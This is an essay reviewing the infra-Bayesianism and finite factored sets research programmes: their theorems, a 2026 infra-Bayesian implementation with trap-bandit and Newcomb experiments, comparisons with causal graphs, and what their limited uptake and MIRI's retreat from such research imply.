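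The results are still narrow compared with what the theory was meant to do. Every episode starts from the same state, so a mistake can't trap the agent permanently. The algorithms save data but not computing time, and nobody knows whether a fast algorithm could match the new bound for robust Markov decision processes. The designer also still has to supply the hypothesis class, and Matolcsi and Kosoy disagreed about whether a manageable class could describe enough of the real world.

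Both works also need only plain credal sets, without the scale factors and constant terms of infradistributions, because each round or episode counts as a single decision and the agent never has to revise its plan partway through. So the results that outside specialists have examined largely leave out the update rule, the most distinctive part of the original theory. They also don't cover the infra-Bayesian logic that Kosoy described to Filan, or her conjecture about what infra-Bayesian agents would do in games that aren't zero-sum.

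### The first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does include the update rule. The paper has 14 joint first authors, and Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago mentored them through SPAR, a programme for supervised AI safety research. A workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted the paper.

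An infradistribution is generally an infinite set, which no computer can store in full. But the worst case always lies at one of the set's corners, and the update rule never creates new corners. If the set starts with only a few corners, the program can store them as a short list of pairs (λμ, b) and update each pair. Aryal and colleagues tested this by giving the agent a list with a single pair, which should make it behave like an ordinary Bayesian agent. In four simple bandit problems, its choices and losses exactly matched a Bayesian agent's.

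#### Two arms with unknown odds

In the first comparison, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step, and an adversary may be choosing them. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, because that arm's worst-case probability is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first.

If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, the agent loses 0.3 per step compared with someone who knew them. A Bayesian who was certain of those numbers would always pick the first arm, and could lose 0.5 per step if the true probabilities were 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent has the better worst case in this sense. But Aryal and colleagues chose these Bayesian priors by hand, putting all the probability on a single corner of the permitted range. They acknowledge that a Bayesian who spread the probability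 evenly over the range would also pick the second arm.

Neither agent learns anything here, so their losses relative to an agent with full knowledge grow in proportion to the number of steps. This is the linear regret reported in the paper. The infra-Bayesian agent has no expected regret if its losses are measured against the guaranteed 0.4, as in Kosoy's papers.

#### The trap bandit

In the most informative experiment, an agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In a safe world, there is nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm occasionally produces a catastrophe with a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is the 0.7 arm, but none to whether the world is risky.

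| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

A "greedy" agent always takes the action that currently looks best. A Bayesian agent that explores by Thompson sampling (acting on a model drawn at random from its beliefs) did almost as badly with the wrong prior and had a catastrophe rate of 0.645.

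The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which the trapped arm causes a catastrophe on 1 per cent of pulls. Each pull of that arm would then add 9.6 to regret on average, and each pull of the worse arm in a safe world would add 0.4. On this reading, the typical infra-Bayesian agent in a risky world pulled the trapped arm once and never again, while the misled Bayesian pulled it about 64 times. That is roughly the number of pulls after which a first catastrophe becomes more likely than not, so the misled Bayesian seems to have learned about the trap by setting it off.

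In a safe world, caution led the typical infra-Bayesian agent to choose the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. The Bayesian agent's low median loss doesn't reflect rare disasters, but including them would raise its average loss only slightly. If one world in a hundred is risky and the Bayesian agent loses about 600 there, its average loss rises by only about 6 and stays far below the infra-Bayesian agent's 39.6.

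The result also depends on how wrong the Bayesian agent's prior was. Once an agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, that arm's expected reward is 0.7 − 10q, where q is the probability the agent assigns to the world being risky. The other arm's expected reward is 0.3, so a Bayesian agent will avoid the trap if q is above about 0.04. A prior of 0.01 is too low, but a Bayesian agent with a prior of even 0.1 would presumably have behaved much like the infra-Bayesian one. The experiment shows that being both wrong and confident is dangerous, but not that Bayesian agents in general fall into traps.

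#### Newcomb's problem

In the version that Aryal and colleagues tested, the visible box holds $1, and the closed box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the $1 behind. The agent took only the closed box when the predictor was right more than 55 per cent of the time, and both boxes when it was less accurate. This is the best policy because taking only the closed box earns 10a dollars on average, where a is the predictor's accuracy, and taking both earns 11 − 10a dollars, so the two are equal when a is 0.55.

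But the program gives the agent the table of payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way predictions depend on its policy, and Aryal and colleagues say the agent has nothing left to learn. Any program that picked the policy with the highest average payoff would do the same. The experiment therefore doesn't address Kosoy's question of what an agent can learn when nobody tells it how the predictor works.

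#### Does the title's claim follow?

The experiments support the claim of beating "classical RL" only in a narrow sense. In these problems, an agent designed to do well in the worst case did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents with badly chosen priors, and no worse than one with the right prior, a result that largely follows from its design. A general claim would require a comparison with robust reinforcement learning methods, which also plan for the worst case. The paper discusses these methods but doesn't test them, and in the problem with two uncertain arms, a simple robust planner would also have picked the second arm. The paper also doesn't compare the agent with one that updates each distribution separately, so the experiments don't show whether the infra-Bayesian update rule made any difference.

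Aryal and colleagues acknowledge most of their program's limits. It handles only finite sets of outcomes, small sets of hypotheses, and problems in which the agent's actions don't change the state of the world. They leave larger problems to future work, some of which is already under way. They present the program as a proof of concept, and it is useful as one. Before it, outsiders who wanted to test infra-Bayesianism had only proofs to work with. The program shows that the theory's central objects can be implemented on a computer, and because the code is public, a sceptic can change the Bayesian's prior and run the trap bandit again.

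### Who else uses it?

Neither Kosoy nor Appel wrote the implementation, so it is the clearest case of other people building on the theory, though it came out of an AI safety programme. It cites two posts from *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, so better explanations may have helped. Most of the other work since 2023, including Gelb's introductions and the 2025 repair to infra-Bayesian physicalism, comes from Kosoy, Appel or people close to them.

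Infra-Bayesianism also seems relevant to proposals for AI systems with safety guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes an approach that combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification. The guarantee is only as good as the world model, so developers have to represent what the model leaves out. The paper lists finding a satisfactory way to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty as a key challenge. Infra-Bayesianism is an obvious candidate, but the problem is still open and the proposal doesn't rely on any particular solution.

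Appel and Kosoy thank Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), among other funders, in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. ARIA runs a programme of similar work, Safeguarded AI, but the paper names only the agency. The grant suggests that a public funder thought the research worth supporting, which is a much weaker endorsement than basing a safety guarantee on it.

Researchers have also applied credal sets to the theory of AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and some of them stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next observations can add up to less than one. Some readers treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds no strong argument for this and considers another reading, in which the missing probability could belong to any of the possible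 observations. For example, if AIXI gives heads 0.5 and tails 0.3, the probability of heads could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and a cautious agent would assign a value of 0.5 to a ticket that pays 1 on heads. This reading can make the agent's values easier to compute.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* mentions a motivation familiar from infra-Bayesianism, the use of imprecise probability where no hypothesis is true, but cites Walley's 1991 book for it. Such work counts as uptake of Kosoy and Appel's theory only where it uses something they added, such as their results on learning.

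## Do finite factored sets do anything that causal graphs cannot?

Outsiders can follow finite factored sets and check the main theorem, so most doubts are about what they add. Causal graphs already let people infer the direction of influence from data, and researchers in many sciences use them, with software that has existed for decades. A rival theory has to do something graphs can't, and alignment researchers also need a reason to think it would help make AI systems safe.

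### Shah's assessment

Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, summarised the theory for the Alignment Newsletter in 2021. He warned that he had taken more liberties than usual and that Garrabrant might not agree with his interpretation. Shah read it as a theory of features. On one view, deep learning matters because neural networks learn which features of their data are relevant, whereas programmers used to design features by hand. Shah thought that finding relevant features was arguably most of intelligent cognition. People can also infer which features cause which, but existing theories of causal inference require the features to be chosen in advance. Shah saw finite factored sets as a way to compare different choices of features and still infer causes.

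Shah's example is a menu with six items: chai, Sprite, lava cake, strawberry sorbet, lasagne and Caesar salad. Each combination of type (drink, dessert or savoury) and temperature (hot or cold) picks out exactly one item. So does each combination of first letter and number of words in the name. First letter and temperature don't work, because lasagne and lava cake are both hot and both begin with L. Shah didn't try to settle which factorization is better in general, but he suggested that someone wondering which items need a glass would prefer type and temperature.

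He also answered the objection that the factors in a factored set determine the outcome completely, while a list of features in machine learning usually leaves out much of the world. He replied that the factors are meant to capture everything in the situation being modelled, and that a real system with limited computing power would have to use only an important subset of them. The theorems would still hold for any variable that this subset determines, but would not cover other variables.

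Shah most valued the causal inference in Garrabrant's two-bit example. Each of X, Y and Z in that example is an exact function of the other two, and Shah said Pearl's models struggle with such cases. He thought inferences like this one were perhaps the best argument for treating larger histories as later in time.

His main reservation was that nobody had yet applied the theory to the problems that motivated it, such as learned features and embedded agency. The only applications were a few small examples of causal inference. He also had no good intuition for why the fundamental theorem is true, although he could follow each step of the proof.

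### Testing the two-bit example

In the two-bit example, Garrabrant's method puts X before Y. A causal graph with only X and Y can't determine which comes first, and adding hidden causes only lets more graphs fit the data.

Adding Z (whether the bits differ) as a third node does settle it. X and Z are independent but become dependent once Y is known, because X and Y together determine Z. This is the usual sign of a collider, so Pearl's method draws arrows from X and Z into Y. No other graph with these three nodes has the same pattern of independence. The graph therefore reproduces Garrabrant's conclusion, even though each variable is an exact function of the other two.

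The inference was not entirely new either. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 method by Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens that infers causal structure from independence between functions of variables, though only for two binary variables. Statisticians had also inferred which of two variables influences the other by assuming that an effect is a function of its cause plus independent noise. Garrabrant's example is the case where the variables are bits and xor replaces addition.

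Garrabrant's defenders can fairly reply that the user of the graph had to think of adding Z, whereas his theory covers every variable definable on the set, including the ones nobody has thought of. But his theorem doesn't show which of them are worth testing.

### Where causal graphs fail

Suppose a roadside sensor records the temperature, and a computer uses the reading to decide whether there is frost. A warning lamp lights up if there is, except that a fault reverses it one time in ten. Two facts about the lamp hold at once:

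- Anyone who knows whether there is frost learns nothing more about the lamp from the exact temperature.
- Anyone who knows the exact temperature learns nothing more about the lamp from being told whether there is frost, because they can work that out.

No causal graph can represent both facts and also the lamp's dependence on the weather. Two nodes joined by an arrow are never d-separated, so the first fact rules out an arrow between temperature and lamp, and the second rules out an arrow between frost and lamp. In a graph with only these three nodes, that leaves the lamp unconnected to the weather. Adding hidden nodes doesn't help, because in every causal graph, if frost d-separates the lamp from the temperature and the temperature d-separates it from frost, then the lamp is d-separated from both together. Garrabrant and colleagues use this property of d-separation, called intersection,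 to prove the same point about an average and a noisy measurement of it. They add that an extended rule, called D-separation with a capital D, doesn't cover the case either.

A factored set can represent the lamp example with two factors, the temperature and the fault. Once we know whether there is frost, the temperature's history contains only the temperature factor, and the lamp's contains only the fault. Once we know the exact temperature, frost can no longer vary, so its history is empty. The lamp's history therefore shares no factor with the temperature's in the first case or with frost's in the second, so both independences hold.

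How much this matters depends on what the graph is for. An engineer who knows how the lamp works can draw arrows from temperature to frost and from frost to lamp. The graph will give correct predictions, although it will not show one of the independences. The problem is more serious for someone trying to discover the mechanism from data, because a standard algorithm that assumes the graph shows every independence may delete both connections to the lamp. Leaving out either temperature or frost avoids this, but someone studying how a detailed description relates to a coarse one needs both.

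The two-bit example is therefore a weak argument for the theory. The lamp example is a stronger one, but the advantage it shows is narrower than a general ability to find causes where Pearl's method can't.

### What "before" means

Garrabrant's conclusion that X comes before Y is weaker than saying that X causes Y. Suppose two screens always show the result of the same coin toss, and an operator watching the second screen usually, but not always, presses a button on heads. The result on the first screen comes before the button press, because it depends only on the coin, while the press also depends on the operator's lapses. But the first screen doesn't cause the press, since unplugging it would not affect what the operator does.

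Garrabrant told Filan that if two variables are copies of each other, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third is "looking at", because they carry the same information. But the question seems to matter if two screens show the same information, an operator watches only the second, and someone has to decide which to repair. Garrabrant could reply that if somebody can unplug one screen, the set of possible outcomes must include some in which the screens differ, so they are no longer copies. This is consistent, but the modeller then has to consider possible interventions when choosing the set. Pearl's graph treats the screens as separate nodes from the start, and the arrow from the second screen to the operator already represents the effect of unplugging it.

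Graph methods that allow for hidden causes have a similar limit when they use only data. In the two-bit example, they can rule out that Y influences X, but they cannot determine whether X influences Y or the two share a hidden cause.

In March 2022 a reader on LessWrong asked what corresponds to Pearl's "do" operator, which represents setting a variable from outside while leaving its causes alone. Shah's example of rain and a wet pavement shows one answer. It has three independent factors: whether it rains, whether the pavement gets wet if it rains, and whether it gets wet if it doesn't. Setting both pavement factors to "dry" and leaving the rain factor alone forces the pavement to be dry, which gives the same result as Pearl's operator. But this requires knowing which factors belong to the pavement. The factored set alone doesn't mark them, so here that knowledge comes from the causal graph.

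### When the numbers hide the structure

One fair coin is enough to violate the assumption that independence in the data is structural. Take a one-bit message that is more often 0 than 1, and encrypt it by taking its xor with a key chosen by flipping a fair coin. The message is independent of the key and also of the encrypted message, which is why the encryption is secure. Someone who sees only the three columns of data can't tell which column is the key and which is the encrypted message, because the two are interchangeable.

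*Factored Space Models* uses a similar example to separate two questions: whether one variable provides information about another, and whether the same source of randomness influences both. The message influences its encrypted form but provides no information about it. Structural independence, the paper's name for orthogonality, concerns the second question, but only the first can be answered from the data.

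Filan asked how anyone could know that the data came from a process of the right kind. Garrabrant suggested treating every observed independence as structural and checking whether the results contradict one another. This check flags the encrypted message, which leads to the same contradiction as two fair coins. It wouldn't catch a process whose probabilities happened to fit a different structure without contradiction, such as the tuned process that produces the two-bit table with Y first.

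Filan also objected to the usual justification for ignoring coincidences, which is that they have probability zero if the underlying probabilities are picked at random from a continuous range. He pointed out that a computer can output only countably many numbers, and these also have probability zero, so the same argument would justify ignoring every probability a computer could assign. Garrabrant agreed that neither his theory nor Pearl's handles this.

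The objection refutes the simple version of the argument but matters less in practice, because most of the numbers a computer can output produce no coincidence. The two-bit table, for example, uses only simple decimals and produces none. The real difficulty is with equal probabilities, because programmers, cryptographers and experimenters choose them on purpose.

### From a theorem to a working method

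When every possible variable is allowed, their number grows very quickly as bits are added. Two bits have 15 variables, three have 4,140, and four have more than ten billion. With three bits, there are about 8.6 million pairs to test for independence, even without conditioning on a third variable. Garrabrant told Filan that the number for ten binary facts was "obnoxiously huge", and gave this as one reason his theory, unlike Pearl's, has few pictures.

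A model with a single factor fits any data, but it explains no independence and implies no order in time. A useful method would have to search for models that explain the observed independences, and cope with the errors that come with finite data. In 2021 Garrabrant thought somebody should be able to write a program to find more examples like his own by searching for a certain kind of proof about time. He expected it to produce good examples even if it never became a practical way to analyse data.

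In January 2023 a reader asked on LessWrong whether anyone was working on an efficient algorithm that could discover dozens or hundreds of causal variables. The reader wanted to learn about objects and physics from video, or to identify the concepts inside a language model. *Factored Space Models* appeared almost two years later and offers neither an algorithm nor an experiment. Causal graphs are far ahead in this respect. Their users also struggle with large problems, but they have had general search algorithms for decades and can run them on real data.

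### Infinite sets

The original theory is limited to finite sets partly for technical reasons, and work on extending it to infinite ones has gone further than the search for an algorithm. Garrabrant gave Filan an example of what goes wrong in the infinite case, using an infinite string of independent bits and the questions of whether every bit is 0 and whether every bit is 1. There can be a positive probability that every bit is 0 only if later bits are nearly certain to be 0, and the same holds for 1. The answer to at least one question is therefore certainly no, which makes the two questions independent in every permitted distribution. But both questions depend on every bit, so it would be absurd to call them orthogonal.

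In September 2021 Appel proposed a way to allow infinitely many factors by restricting which variables count. For strings of bits, the restriction permits a yes-or-no question only if some fixed, finite number of bits always settles it. This excludes Garrabrant's two questions and the question of whether a string contains finitely many ones. A question with a continuous range of answers can still depend on every bit, such as the question of which number between 0 and 1 has those bits as its binary digits. Appel found that history, orthogonality and time worked much as they do in the finite theory under this restriction, but one direction of the fundamental theorem became so hard to prove that Appel gave up on it.

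In November 2023 Mayer published a proof about spaces with finitely many factors, each of which may have infinitely many values. He proved that two events in such a space are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent. This supports Garrabrant's 2021 conjecture about infinite sets. Mayer also found an example in which the definition of history does not carry over straightforwardly to infinite spaces.

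These results answer the complaint that the theory could describe only toy problems with a handful of outcomes. They don't make the theory easier to use, and the hoped-for applications to physics are still some way off because continuous time would probably need infinitely many factors.

### Factored space models

*Factored Space Models* is the fullest reply to people who doubted that the theory adds anything to causal graphs. It builds on a reformulation that Mayer published in 2023. Garrabrant started with a bare set and divided it up, whereas the reformulation starts with the factors and treats an outcome as a list of values, one for each factor. Variables are functions of outcomes, as in ordinary probability theory. A model of some data consists of the factors and a rule that maps each outcome to an observation. The model fits the data if some choice of independent probabilities for the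 factors reproduces the observed frequencies.

Structural independence is defined in the same way as orthogonality, so variables are structurally independent when their histories share no factor. By the main theorem, this holds exactly when the variables are statistically independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent. This theorem is essentially Garrabrant's fundamental theorem, with a proof by Mayer that Garrabrant and colleagues consider more elegant.

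The paper also proves a stronger version, in which an independence is structural if it holds for every distribution in some region, however small. This follows because independence is an equation between polynomials, and a polynomial that equals zero throughout a small region equals zero everywhere. So someone who could adjust each source of randomness slightly could tell a structural independence from a coincidence.

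The paper illustrates this with two fair coins, but its example contains a mistake. The paper claims that if the first coin becomes slightly biased, that coin is no longer independent of whether the coins differ. In fact it remains independent as long as the second coin is fair, because a match is then equally likely whatever the first coin shows. Breaking the independence requires biasing the second coin. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

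#### What the paper claims over d-separation

The classic theorem about d-separation has the same form but covers only the variables that are nodes in the graph, while the new theorem also covers every function of them, such as the sum of two nodes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the older theorem follows from theirs by converting any causal graph into a factored space model. As in the wet pavement example, each node gets one factor for every combination of values that its direct causes can take. In the resulting model, nodes are structurally independent exactly when they are d-separated in the graph, and one node comes strictly before another exactly when it is an ancestor of that node in the graph.

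Whenever a causal graph displays all the independences among its variables, some factored space model does too. But a factored space model may have no matching graph, as the example of the lamp and the frost shows. In this sense, factored space models are proven to be strictly more expressive than causal graphs.

Finite factored sets can also be much larger than causal graphs. The graph in the gas grill example has seven nodes, so if every variable has two values, there are 128 possible outcomes. The recipe gives one factor to each of the four nodes without causes and four to each of the other three, making 16 factors and 65,536 underlying possibilities. A single node with ten binary causes would need 1,024 factors. Anyone whose variables are already known and at the same level of detail has little reason to give up the graph, and the paper calls graphs a powerful tool in such cases.

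#### Levels of abstraction

Finite factored sets are intended for systems that people describe at several levels. The temperature of a gas is an exact function of the energies of its particles, and the position of an object in a picture may be a function of the pixels. Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover such high-level variables from raw data, so they can't start with a list of the right nodes.

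Another approach, causal abstraction, already connects different levels by using a separate causal model for each and a translation between them. Researchers have applied it to neural networks, for instance to test whether a network's internal workings match a simpler algorithm. Factored space models would put both levels in one model, so that one could ask whether a coarse variable is independent of a fine one. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that causal abstraction needs separate models because a single graph can't represent exact relationships between levels. A theorem about factored space models might one day simplify causal abstraction. Garrabrant and colleagues say they are interested in applying their ideas to neural networks, but they don't develop this, so of the two approaches only causal abstraction has a practical record.

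### Who else has used the theory?

*Factored Space Models* has six co-authors, four affiliated with MIRI and two university researchers, Leon Lang of Amsterdam and Holger Dell of Frankfurt and Copenhagen. Lang worked on the exposition of the main proof, and Dell gave regular feedback and edited the paper in detail. They engaged with the work more than a citation would require, but as co-authors they were not independent readers.

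Outside this group, LessWrong users have raised more questions about factored sets than they have produced results. Besides the readers who asked about the "do" operator and about learning causal variables, one asked whether factored sets help explain how to update everyday beliefs. In January 2024 another writer worked on translating factored sets into Bayes nets, the probabilistic form of causal graphs. This is a sensible way to find out what the new theory adds, but it is still work on the theory itself rather than an application to another problem.

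### What has become of the alignment applications?

By December 2024, nobody had used the theory to analyse or build an AI system for any of the alignment applications that Garrabrant listed in 2021. The mathematical groundwork had improved, especially for variables that determine one another, but *Factored Space Models* still presented neural network interpretability and the modelling of agents as possible future work.

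Interpretability is perhaps the clearest potential application of factored sets. Filan complained in 2021 that some researchers began with a list of concepts they had decided were real, then tested whether single neurons or combinations of neurons matched them better. Garrabrant hoped that statistics could help choose the concepts, just as they favour colour over "grue" in his example. Researchers have since developed other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, that extract features from a network without such a list, so factored sets would now have to improve on those methods too.

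Garrabrant returned to counterfactuals in a late 2022 post on what he calls counterfactability. In the roadside example, "What if there had been frost?" has a single answer for the lamp, which responds only to frost, but not for things that depend on the exact temperature. Using this distinction to design an agent would still require a way to find the right factors.

The case for needing a new theory of time is weaker. Garrabrant's example of a practical safety question that led him back to thinking about time was myopia, the idea of building an AI system that pursues only short-term goals. Filan suggested that ordinary clock time would do, since one could specify a system that cares only about the next ten seconds. Garrabrant answered that people can't generally look at a system and tell what it is optimising for, so they couldn't check whether it met the specification. This is a serious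 problem, but a better definition of time wouldn't solve it. Garrabrant then acknowledged that his original thought about myopia had been about counterfactuals and the boundary between an agent and its environment.

The causal loops that first motivated the theory are also unresolved. Filan asked what detail a perfect prediction leaves out in Newcomb's problem. Garrabrant replied that this version doesn't really need abstraction, because one can treat the player's decision as a single variable that affects both the contents of the box and the player's action, without creating a loop.

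He thought the difficulty begins when the player can also partly simulate Omega, and so learn something about Omega's prediction of their choice. A complete simulation of the player wouldn't fit inside the player's own reasoning, so they can see only a coarser version of it, which the theory allows to come first. *Factored Space Models* speculates that the same idea might help explain language models that can be described as thinking about their own thinking, but nobody has turned it into a worked model of such a system.

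## What can limited uptake tell us about a research programme?

Someone who can't follow the mathematics of either theory can still see that few people use it. That is evidence against the theory, because researchers who come across a valuable idea have a reason to take it up. The evidence is weaker if valuable ideas also often go unused, for instance because hardly anyone reads them.

### An illustrative calculation

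The numbers here are invented, only to show how the reasoning works. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 research programmes are valuable, meaning that they would eventually help people make AI systems safe, and that the other 900 are not.

If a programme takes months to read, most researchers will neglect it whether or not it is valuable. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 such programmes are valuable, and that researchers neglect 80 per cent of the valuable ones and 95 per cent of the others. They then neglect 80 valuable programmes and 855 others, so a neglected programme has about an 8.6 per cent chance of being valuable, which is only slightly lower than the 10 per cent chance for all 1,000.

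If a programme takes only an afternoon to read, more people will find out what it is worth. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programmes are valuable, and that people now neglect 50 per cent of the valuable ones and 90 per cent of the others. The chance that a neglected programme is valuable falls to 50 in 860, or about 5.8 per cent.

A negative verdict from someone who spent months studying a programme is stronger evidence against it than limited uptake. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programmes are valuable, and that such readers, who make mistakes, reject 30 per cent of the valuable ones and 70 per cent of the others. They would then reject 660 programmes, 30 of them valuable, so a rejected programme would have about a 4.5 per cent chance of being valuable.

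| What an outsider observes | Chance of this if the programme is valuable | Chance of this if it is not | The 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect, when reading is costly | 0.8 | 0.95 | 8.6% |
| Neglect, when reading is cheap | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.8% |
| A negative verdict from a careful reader | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.5% |
| A favourable verdict from a careful reader | 0.7 | 0.3 | 21% |
| Use by other people, when reading is costly | 0.2 | 0.05 | 31% |

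The bottom two rows use the same assumptions. For a theory that is hard to read, years of silence lower the estimate by about one and a half percentage points, while real use by outsiders would triple it. For an outsider, a single good application is therefore much stronger evidence than the silence.

The starting estimate matters more than any of this evidence. An admirer who begins at 50 per cent would still be at 46 per cent after seeing others neglect a demanding theory, and at 30 per cent after a careful reader rejected it.

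### Which case fits which theory?

Infra-Bayesianism was hard to learn, at least for its first few years. Newer introductions and public code have since made it easier, so if researchers continue to ignore it, that will be stronger evidence against it than it was in 2021.

Infra-Bayesianism has also received a mostly negative review from a careful reader, Matolcsi. Applying both rows would lower 10 per cent to about 3.9 per cent, but this is valid only if the review and the neglect are independent. His review probably put some people off, so applying both would partly count his opinion twice. He also reviewed the theory before the regret bounds of 2024 and 2025.

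Finite factored sets are easier to assess than infra-Bayesianism, because a reader can learn the definitions and follow the main theorem in far less time. Neglect therefore counts somewhat more against finite factored sets. But using the theory takes much more effort than learning it. Somebody who wanted to apply it to a neural network would first have to invent a search method that its developers don't have, and a competent reader might see promise in the theory and still put it aside for that reason. A fair figure for finite factored sets is probably between 5.8 and 8.6 per cent.

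### Staff and money

Small research groups produce less for other people to use, and Kosoy's group, CORAL, is very small. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated request on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Kosoy asked for about a year's salary and costs to hire a third researcher to join her and Appel. Manifund lists the request as "Not funded", with nothing raised and no comments.

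The group did have some funding, however. Kosoy reported spending about $400,000 in the previous year, which came from ARIA, MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes. In one round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $339,900 for the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a non-profit on whose board Kosoy sits. That was for the whole organisation, so the share for her research may have been much smaller.

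ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists one of her projects at ALTER, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", as closed. This doesn't necessarily mean anyone was disappointed with it, since projects also close when their grants run out, and at least one other mathematical project on the list is closed too.

Several funders with their own advisers thought the work worth paying for, and the failure on Manifund is stronger evidence about that site's donors than about the agenda. Money also seems to be only part of the difficulty. Of the three likely causes of failure Kosoy listed for the new post, two were that she might not find a suitable researcher and that the one she hired might not be skilled enough.

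A shortage of staff explains slow progress better than it explains a shortage of outside users, since other employers pay them. Even a larger group might not have worked much on infra-Bayesianism. The request lists three priorities: a theory of how learning algorithms exploit the fact that complicated things are built from simpler parts, agents that reason about their own thinking, and interactions between several agents. Only the third mentions infra-Bayesianism. In Manifund's *Theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on LTA*, another researcher proposes to build on Kosoy's recent "frugal compositional languages" and the wider agenda, rather than on infra-Bayesianism specifically. Researchers can evidently be interested in the agenda without being interested in infra-Bayesianism.

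### What happened at MIRI

MIRI, the organisation best placed to adopt either theory, was retreating from research when the two theories appeared. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) dates the start of this retreat to late 2020 and 2021, just after the infra-Bayesian posts and around the time of Garrabrant's talk. It kept its Agent Foundations team the same size in 2021 and 2022, and said in a later strategy update that it had made no effort to expand the team.

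In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explained that the staff had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI work. Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, no longer expected this type of work to yield significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had decided against giving the team a different focus or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella.

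MIRI's decision to stop supporting Agent Foundations is more informative than a lack of response from outsiders, because MIRI's leaders had worked with Garrabrant for years and had once ranked finite factored sets among their largest results. A MIRI staff member wrote in the discussion that the leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it, although he thought it was good that the research existed.

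But Soares and Yudkowsky were pessimistic about far more than factored sets. According to MIRI, they thought that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all with its present intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter. Somebody who believes this will drop a valuable theory as readily as a worthless one. The chance of neglect is then nearly the same in both columns of the calculation, so the original 10 per cent hardly changes.

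The change also took time from people who might have used the theories. Demski, who had once advertised for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism, was on the same team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he reported spending much of his research time in the first half of the year on the decision process, and later on grant applications and job-hunting. He had been out of work for over a month, had not yet secured funding, and had opened an account where readers could pay him directly.

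Demski also said that some of MIRI's research was secret, which he thought had slowed it down by cutting off feedback. There was always an idea that if the researchers came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but he never found out what. Infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets were both public, so secrecy can't explain why they have few users. But an organisation is likely to leave a good theory unused if it has no clear plan for using it.

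### Is there time for theory?

Many people leave this kind of work alone because they expect it to arrive too late. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when artificial general intelligence would come. The median estimate was nine years away and the mean 14.6, with one person at 52. The infra-Bayesian programme took about four years to go from its first posts to its first substantial bounds on learning, so on the median estimate it has time for perhaps two more steps of that size. ARIA gives a similar reason for redirecting Safeguarded AI, citing the rapid advance of frontier AI. It now aims to build tools that AI agents can use to produce formally verified work, and to demonstrate them in cybersecurity.

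When researchers avoid all slow theory because they expect advanced AI soon, their neglect of a particular programme is weaker evidence about its quality, because they haven't judged it individually. Their belief in short timelines also gives a separate reason to doubt the programme's practical value. The calculation defined a valuable programme as one that would help make AI systems safe. If these researchers are right about the timing, even a correct and deep theory would arrive too late to meet that definition.

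Some readers of MIRI's announcement disputed that reason. One pointed out that a pause in AI development is useful only if people do something with the extra time, and asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause wouldn't support research to fill it. This is close to what Kosoy says about policies of delay. Another had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that such research might be critical and should be ready for a period when AI systems can help carry it forward. After talking to the team, this reader concluded that the team would be better off in its own organisation, where it could raise its own money and choose its own direction.

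A period of AI-assisted research could give theoretical work another way to become useful, but that does not favour these two theories in particular. If AI systems become able to do years of mathematics in weeks, they may extend infra-Bayesianism, or they may find something better and make the earlier work unnecessary.

### Where the rest of the field went

Most alignment researchers now work on language models and can test an idea on a real system within days. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates the number of full-time-equivalent researchers working on each approach.

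| Approach | Estimated researchers | Outputs listed for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 44 |
| Causal abstractions | 10–30 | 3 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 6 |

Sparse coding includes work on sparse autoencoders. Factored space models are one item under natural abstractions, a group of theories about where concepts come from, and have no entry of their own. Garrabrant is not among the researchers named in the natural abstractions entry.

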